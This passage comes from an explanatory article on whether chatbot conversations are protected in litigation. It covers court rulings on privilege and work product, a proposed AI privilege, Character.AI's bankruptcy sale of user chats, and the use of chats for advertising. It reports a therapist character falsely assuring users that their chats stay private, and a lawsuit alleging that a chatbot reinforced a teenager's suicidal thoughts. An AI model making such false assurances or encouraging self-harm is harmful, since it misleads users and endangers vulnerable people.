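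In June, a Texas judge protected the chats of someone who did have a lawyer. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the case, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Judge Grant Dorfman privately read the ChatGPT conversations that Tate had withheld and held that a non-lawyer's conversations can be work product under Texas rules, which cover material prepared "by or for a party". But he ordered Tate to hand over the pages that were not work product, and *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tate also had to disclose which discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

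*Tate* is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with *Heppner*. The difference is better explained by the rules the courts applied than by whether a lawyer directed the work. The Texas rule protects a party's own preparation, whereas Rakoff thought the federal doctrine in a criminal case did not. Lee and colleagues write that all four civil rulings distinguish *Heppner* on the ground that the client there worked without a lawyer's direction. But the party in *Tate* had lawyers and may also have worked without their direction, and Patti ruled a week before Rakoff published his reasons and did not mention *Heppner*.

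The day after *Tate*, New York trial judge Rhonda Fischer cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for a user's chats (*Assini v Hayward*; Fischer, 2026). The plaintiffs in a business dispute wanted the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used for his court filings, and any that mentioned the plaintiffs, their company or the case. Fischer found Dominguez Braswell's reasoning persuasive and noted that *Heppner* was a criminal case.

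*Assini* is the most useful of these rulings for users because it protected chats that OpenAI still had, which the user could not have kept private merely by refusing to hand over his own copy. But Recchio had to find out about the subpoena and object in time. Fischer also left open a later order and did not consider whether the Stored Communications Act would have barred the disclosure anyway.

Two rulings from late 2026 show how litigants can get into trouble even where courts protect their notes. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports on *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December. Alan Tillman, a defendant without a lawyer, had given OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had not uploaded the files, because they stayed on his drive. The judge held that giving Codex access counted as submitting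 the files to it, and that Tillman had broken the protective order by not first certifying in writing how Codex handled deletion, access and security.

The other ruling concerned an expert witness whose team had used AI to choose the documents she reviewed. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a federal judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and the rules require experts to disclose that basis. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. Storing them only briefly protected no one in that case, because the side relying on the expert needed them.

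### Where the courts divide

The Texas Lawbook points out that Rakoff never had to decide whether Heppner had waived work product protection, because he held that the documents did not qualify for it. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing an emerging split over whether using a public AI tool waives the protection.

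Judges disagree about whether a client who has a lawyer can create work product alone. Rakoff said no and Dorfman said yes, though they applied different rules. Judges also disagree about confidentiality. Rakoff thought Anthropic's policy left Heppner with no reasonable expectation of it, while Dominguez Braswell thought users could reasonably expect some confidentiality even though companies collect their data.

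The civil rulings protected chatbot conversations, if at all, as preparation for a lawsuit, and do not establish that attorney-client privilege covers the conversations themselves. All these decisions come from trial-level judges, so other courts may choose which to follow. Advocate Magazine's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* argued in May that California law gives clients a better basis for resisting waiver than the federal law in *Heppner*, but no California appeals court had yet settled the question.

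### Four ways to use a chatbot

The table compares a client's position in four situations. It assumes that the client has a lawyer, except where it mentions people representing themselves.

| Situation | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account, training allowed | Weak: no lawyer in the conversation, and consumer terms allow training and disclosure | No under *Heppner* if the client acts alone; possible under *Tate*; stronger in civil cases for people representing themselves |
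| Personal account, training opt-out | Slightly better on confidentiality, but still no lawyer in the conversation | The same |
| Business account, no direction from a lawyer | Better on confidentiality, but the client still has to show that the communication was with a lawyer | The same |
| Use directed by a lawyer | Possible, especially under commercial terms | Strong if the material is for litigation |

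The opt-out probably helps less than people expect. If the February 2025 policy applied to Heppner, he may have had about the same protection as someone who opts out today. Rakoff still found no confidentiality, and the disclosure clause applied whatever the user chose. Del Pizzo and Singh suggest that a court might decide differently if a tool did not train on its users' text or reserve the right to keep and use it. A consumer setting usually provides only some of these protections.

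A business account addresses the policy more directly, because Anthropic's February 2025 policy did not apply when the company processed data for a commercial customer, such as an employer that provided Claude for Work. A court would have to look at the customer's contract and policies instead. But even if Heppner had used a business account, Claude would still not have been a lawyer, and his lawyers would still not have asked for the reports. The National Law Review notes that different privacy terms or a lawyer's involvement could change the outcome, though changing only the terms would leave most of Rakoff's reasons in place.

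A lawyer's direction makes more of a difference. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might "arguably" have acted like a professional working as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant who helped a lawyer advise a client. An accountant has no attorney-client privilege of his own, but the lawyer's privilege can extend to his help. Rakoff's suggestion can be consistent with his insistence on a human relationship, because the client's relationship in this situation is with the lawyer, though Curl and Kshirsagar see the two as inconsistent.

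"Arguably" leaves the question open, and the communication would still have to be confidential. If a lawyer sent a client to a free chatbot, the privacy policy could therefore still weaken the claim of privilege. The safest arrangement is probably for the lawyer to ask the client in writing to use, for a stated purpose, a tool whose provider has promised not to train on the text or disclose it voluntarily. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) draws a similar line between consumer tools and business tools that clients use at a lawyer's direction.

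None of the rulings on work product would do much to protect the tenant's first question, about whether it is lawful to withhold rent, because nobody was yet preparing for a lawsuit. If the landlord later went to court and the tenant used ChatGPT to draft a defence, the tenant would have a much better claim to work-product protection for those conversations.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

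This gap is the best argument for the "AI privilege" that Sam Altman called for in 2025. People ask chatbots about contracts, taxes, illnesses and marriages long before any dispute, often because they can't afford a professional. The work-product doctrine doesn't protect those conversations, and attorney-client privilege protects them only if they are part of a communication with a lawyer. A new privilege could let people ask frank questions without creating evidence against themselves.

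One argument against an AI privilege is that any privilege keeps relevant evidence from a court. Judges interpret even attorney-client privilege narrowly for that reason. A broad AI privilege might have kept prosecutors from reading Heppner's reports, and might also prevent British Columbia from using the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats to show what OpenAI knew. Legislators could write exceptions for crimes and threats, but the limits would be hard to draw because people use the same chatbot for legal questions, recipes and violent fantasies, sometimes in one conversation.

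Robbins objects that a chatbot has none of the duties that justify the existing privileges, and Rakoff adopted this objection. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can lose the licence to practise, whereas an AI company writes its own terms and can give itself permission to disclose. Legislators could address the objection by limiting the privilege to services that accept comparable duties, such as not training on the conversations, letting staff read them only for narrow reasons, and not disclosing them voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to change their consumer terms and parts of their abuse review before their users could benefit.

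AI companies also have an interest in the outcome, because a privilege could make it harder for opponents such as the news publishers to get chat logs. That would depend on whether the company could invoke the privilege or only the user could.

Curl and Kshirsagar make a narrower proposal. They doubt that a user can have an attorney-client relationship with software, and want courts to ask whether the user prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it would reveal privileged communications, and whether the user took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. They would leave companies' use of data to consumer protection law. Their approach would protect the tenant who translates a lawyer's letter, but not the tenant who has no lawyer and no lawsuit.

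OpenAI has used its own terms against a user's privacy claim. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August the company asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit because the plaintiff had accepted its terms of use and privacy policy, which it said "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Altman was asking for a change in the law and OpenAI's lawyers were relying on the law as it stands, so the two positions don't formally contradict each other. But the lawyers' argument closely resembles Rakoff's, and a prosecutor could quote it against a ChatGPT user who claims that a conversation was confidential.

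## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale or sharing of chats

Chats can also pass to a new owner when the company storing them goes bankrupt. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its users talk to invented characters, some of which play friends, lovers or therapists, so many of the chats are intimate.

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and warned that it would close the platform if nobody offered to keep it running. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that at least seven families had sued over suicides or mental harm they attributed to the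 chatbots.

### What is for sale

Character.AI announced the results of its auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would receive users' chats, along with the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, but would not receive the chats. Character.AI values the Smirks and Pangs bid at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

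Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose it as a "stalking horse", a bidder whose opening offer others have to beat. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret to protect the backer's investment strategy. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

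Some reports put the number of users at about 20 million. The Illinois Attorney General's Office reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). A Justice Department filing gives a figure of 12 million monthly users worldwide. These figures are compatible, since many accounts are probably inactive and one person can have several. The stored data links each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and includes risk scores for users the company flagged.

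Character.AI now promises not to transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to Smirks and Pangs. This concession is important, but it may not cover everything children wrote. The states objected to the sale of chats that users created when they were minors. Someone who wrote about self-harm at 16 and is now 19 could have an adult account that still contains those chats. The company might also miss children who gave a false age, unless its age checks had caught them.

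### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

Congress wrote the current rule in 2005, after cases such as that of Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list in 2000 despite having promised never to share it. anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) summarises the two relevant sections of the Bankruptcy Code, 363 and 332. A court works through the following questions:

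1. Did the company give customers a policy that prohibits the transfer of their personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties? If not, section 363 places no special limit on selling it.
2. Was that policy in force on the day the bankruptcy case began? Section 363 looks only at the policy in force on that day.
3. Is the proposed sale consistent with the policy? If so, the rule does not require an ombudsman.
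4. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, has the US Trustee appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman? The US Trustee is the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. The appointment must come at least seven days before the hearing, and the ombudsman advises the court on what customers would lose or gain and on ways to reduce the harm.
5. Has anyone shown that the sale would break another law? If not, the court may approve it after notice and a hearing, and after considering the terms and circumstances.

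Using the policy in effect on the bankruptcy filing date gives the court one clear version to read, but it also gives a struggling company a reason to loosen its policy before filing. Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July 2026, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets", according to the US Trustee's filing. The Trustee asked the company to explain what earlier versions had allowed and how it had told users about the changes.

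The July update may not have made much difference, because a version dated August 2025 already had a "Business Transfers" clause, under which the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger or a sale of assets. But the clause does not settle whether people who joined under older versions had agreed to such a transfer.

In the policy, Character.AI also told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company argued in October that the policy permitted the transfer, so the court did not need an ombudsman. The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". On the wording alone, the company's reading is plausible, because a clause specifically about business sales can be an exception to a general promise not to sell data. Similarly, California's privacy law does not treat a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a "sale" if the new owner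 takes control of the business and uses the data as the law allows. The new owner must also respect opt-outs that users gave the old one.

When users asked the chatbot about sharing conversations, its answer differed from the policy. The Trustee's filing quotes it as replying that it would not share them "without your explicit permission". In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a therapist character promised that everything would stay between it and the user. A model playing a therapist can easily produce such a sentence regardless of the company's policy, but a regulator could still consider it deceptive because the company offered the character to the public.

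The 2005 rule also fits chats poorly. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information lists contact details and financial identifiers, such as names, addresses and card numbers. Other information about a person counts only in narrower circumstances, for example if disclosing it would let someone contact or identify that person. The definition works well for a toy shop's mailing list, but it is less clear whether it covers a conversation about an eating disorder with the name removed, even if the text still identifies its author.

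At a hearing on 30 October, Shannon did not require an ombudsman but "strongly encourage[d]" the company to consider one. The court later ordered the appointment at the states' urging, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November, which left her 19 days before the hearing.

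### What the court required of 23andMe's buyer

The best-known recent precedent is 23andMe, a genetic testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. In its privacy statement, the company reserved the right to transfer their data in a bankruptcy but promised that the statement would still apply under the new owner. The court still had an ombudsman examine the sale. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent.

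The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and the judge approved that sale on 27 June 2025. TTAM agreed to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies and continue to let customers delete their data. It also agreed to email customers before the sale closed, create a privacy advisory board, and limit later transfers of genetic data.

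The court did not require customers to opt in to the sale, so TTAM received the data of people who did nothing. About 1.9 million customers, or 15%, had asked 23andMe to delete their data by June. The case shows that a court can obtain real protections when regulators object and the buyer accepts conditions. TTAM had good reason to accept them because it planned to run the same service and needed customers' trust.

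Smirks and Pangs originally wanted very different terms, which it set out in a contract signed on 16 November for its opening bid of $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract required a court order that let the chats move "without requiring any further consent" from anyone and freed the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations. The order could not impose duties that the buyer had not accepted. Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed.

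These terms limit the judge's bargaining power. If Shannon added conditions that Smirks and Pangs rejected, the buyer might be able to walk away. The backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, could then take its place, but if that deal also failed, the platform might close. The final bid is more than three times as high as the earlier one and leaves out minors' accounts, so the parties have changed at least some of the terms. The company's announcement also describes Smirks and Pangs as "committed" to Character.AI's privacy standards, but that statement is much harder to enforce than a condition in a court order.

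### What the states and privacy groups want

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale on the proposed terms. They want any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and to include protections for everyone else. In November they asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder and to deny it a $350,000 fee if another buyer won, but Shannon approved the opening bid.

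They object mainly that the November contract would let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policies and requests to delete data, and resell the chats without telling anyone. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was more optimistic in October, telling Smalley that the earlier policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a change. That should be true if the court writes it into the order. Otherwise, users would depend on regulators to challenge the new owner under consumer protection law.

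The states had made similar requests from the start. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October they wanted any buyer to honour opt-outs. The company's template sale contract then left out all nine of their conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). Character.AI responds that Smirks and Pangs is buying a platform to run and is not a "data buyer", and that users can keep using the platform only if their accounts and chat histories move with it.

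This distinction is reasonable, because many users would be upset to lose characters and conversations they had built up over years. But it doesn't justify letting the buyer use the chats for something else, or not asking users first. Saubestre proposes requiring users to opt in. Because most people ignore emails about privacy, this might leave the buyer with far fewer accounts, which would lower the price and leave less money for creditors. One compromise would be to transfer an account only when its owner next logs in and agrees, and to delete the rest after a deadline.

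The states also want the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. Such models can sometimes reproduce personal details even after the company has deleted the chats. Jones cites two FTC orders as precedents, one that made the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy algorithms built with young children's data, and another that covered the photo app Everalbum's facial recognition.

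Those orders came from cases about unlawful data collection, which the bankruptcy court has not found here. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used children's emotional disclosures to improve its models without their parents' consent. The company told its proposed buyer that it had records showing where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are accurate, Thomson could use them to find out whether the problem affects one model or all of them. The platform might survive the exclusion of one model, but it would probably end if all of them were destroyed.

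### Does bankruptcy free a company from its privacy duties?

Bankruptcy does not legally free a company from all its privacy obligations, although Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), described it as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" in a remark reproduced in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. A company operating in bankruptcy must still obey state law, and the pause on lawsuits during bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection rules. Federal law still restricts companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Under section 363, a proven violation of another law can also block a sale that goes against the company's privacy policy.

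Schroeder's remark better describes what happens in practice. The special limits depend on a policy the company wrote itself, and most large chatbot providers reserve the right to transfer data when they sell the business. OpenAI's policy does, and Anthropic's has a similar clause. Google at least promises, in its general privacy policy, to notify people before their information becomes subject to a different policy. If one of these companies went bankrupt, its lawyers could argue, as Character.AI's did, that the policy did not prohibit a transfer and that section 363 required no ombudsman.

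Enforcement also becomes harder after a sale. Courts often let a buyer take assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, and Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) requests this. The privacy duties survive, but a user who had been misled would then have to claim against the old company, which would have no business and many other creditors, and may be unable to pay.

Suppose the tenant had asked a character posing as a lawyer about withholding rent. Unless the court changes the deal, the conversation will move with the account to Smirks and Pangs around the end of December. The landlord's lawyer could then subpoena the new owner, whose policy on resisting such demands might be weaker. The tenant can still delete the account before the transfer, as Character.AI reminded users when it filed for bankruptcy.

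### The evidence that deletion can destroy

Deleting chats keeps them from a buyer, but it can also erase the best evidence of what a chatbot told a child. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her case has settled, but other families may not yet know what their children wrote. If a worried parent deletes a child's account without first exporting the data, a court might never see the conversation.

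Character.AI already has to preserve evidence for lawsuits it can reasonably expect. The announced deal makes this duty harder to meet because the company would keep the minors' data after selling the rest of its business. In the announcement, the company does not explain who would store that data, who would pay, or when it would be deleted. Leaving the minors' accounts out of the sale therefore doesn't alone make their data safe. The court could have an independent custodian keep the data encrypted, release a child's chats only to the family or under a court order, and erase the rest after a fixed period.

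Deleting all the risk scores could also cause harm. If the company had flagged an adult for trying to contact children, a new owner without that record might have to discover the danger again. But some scores are probably wrong, and the buyer could misuse the scores. The court could restrict their use to safety and require the buyer to delete old ones.

### Using chats for advertising without selling them

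A provider can make money from chats without selling them. On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. If the tenant asks Meta AI about moving house, Meta can show them advertisements for removal companies without giving those companies the conversation.

Meta initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used the chatbot could not opt out of this use of their chats, though they could adjust the topics of the ads they saw. Meta said it would not target ads based on conversations about sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Unpaid rent isn't on that list, although a question about it could reveal that someone is short of money.

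The other large providers have made different choices.

| Chatbot | Are chats used to choose advertisements? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (from December 2025) | Yes, outside the excluded regions | Adjust advertising topics, or stop using Meta AI |
| ChatGPT (from February 2026) | Yes, on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, where OpenAI shows advertisements | Turn off personalisation, or pay for a plan without advertisements |
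| Gemini (Google's help pages in 2024 and 2025) | No; Google promised to tell users if this changed | No setting needed |
| Claude (Anthropic's statement of February 2026) | No; Anthropic said Claude would carry no advertisements | No setting needed |

Google's statement covered the Gemini app but not its search engine, where it shows ads beside AI answers. Anthropic did not rule out changing its position, but promised to explain why if it did.

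Like OpenAI, Meta says that it does not give advertisers people's conversations. This protects the text well, but advertisers can still infer some of what it reveals. If a debt adviser advertises to people who have discussed rent arrears and a tenant clicks, the adviser can guess something about the tenant's finances. Using chats for advertising also gives a provider a commercial reason to store and analyse them. A safety team may need only a score from an old conversation, but an advertising system benefits from a detailed record of what someone wants.

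### Three promises that users can confuse

A company that promises not to sell data can still profit from it or pass it on in other ways. Character.AI wrote in October that it does not share chat content for advertising. As anoni.net points out, this covers sharing but not the company's own use of chats. Character.AI could keep that promise and still use chats to choose advertisements itself, just as Meta can target advertising without selling anyone's messages.

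Promises about selling and advertising don't stop a provider from passing chats to contractors who work on its instructions. Connected apps are different because the user has asked for a service from another company, which usually handles the data under its own policy.

ChatGPT can connect to the property website Zillow, for example. If the tenant uses it to look for a cheaper flat, Zillow must receive at least the details needed for the search, such as the area and maximum rent. Deleting the chat from ChatGPT would not delete Zillow's record. OpenAI's promise not to sell data would not stop Zillow from transferring that record if Zillow sold its business. A landlord who wanted to prove that the tenant was planning to leave could also ask Zillow for the record.

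These differences matter in the Character.AI case because the states object to more than the sale itself. Even if the court approves Smirks and Pangs as the new owner, it can separately decide whether the company may use old chats for advertising, give them to contractors or sell them again. Shannon is due to hear the objections on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around 31 December.
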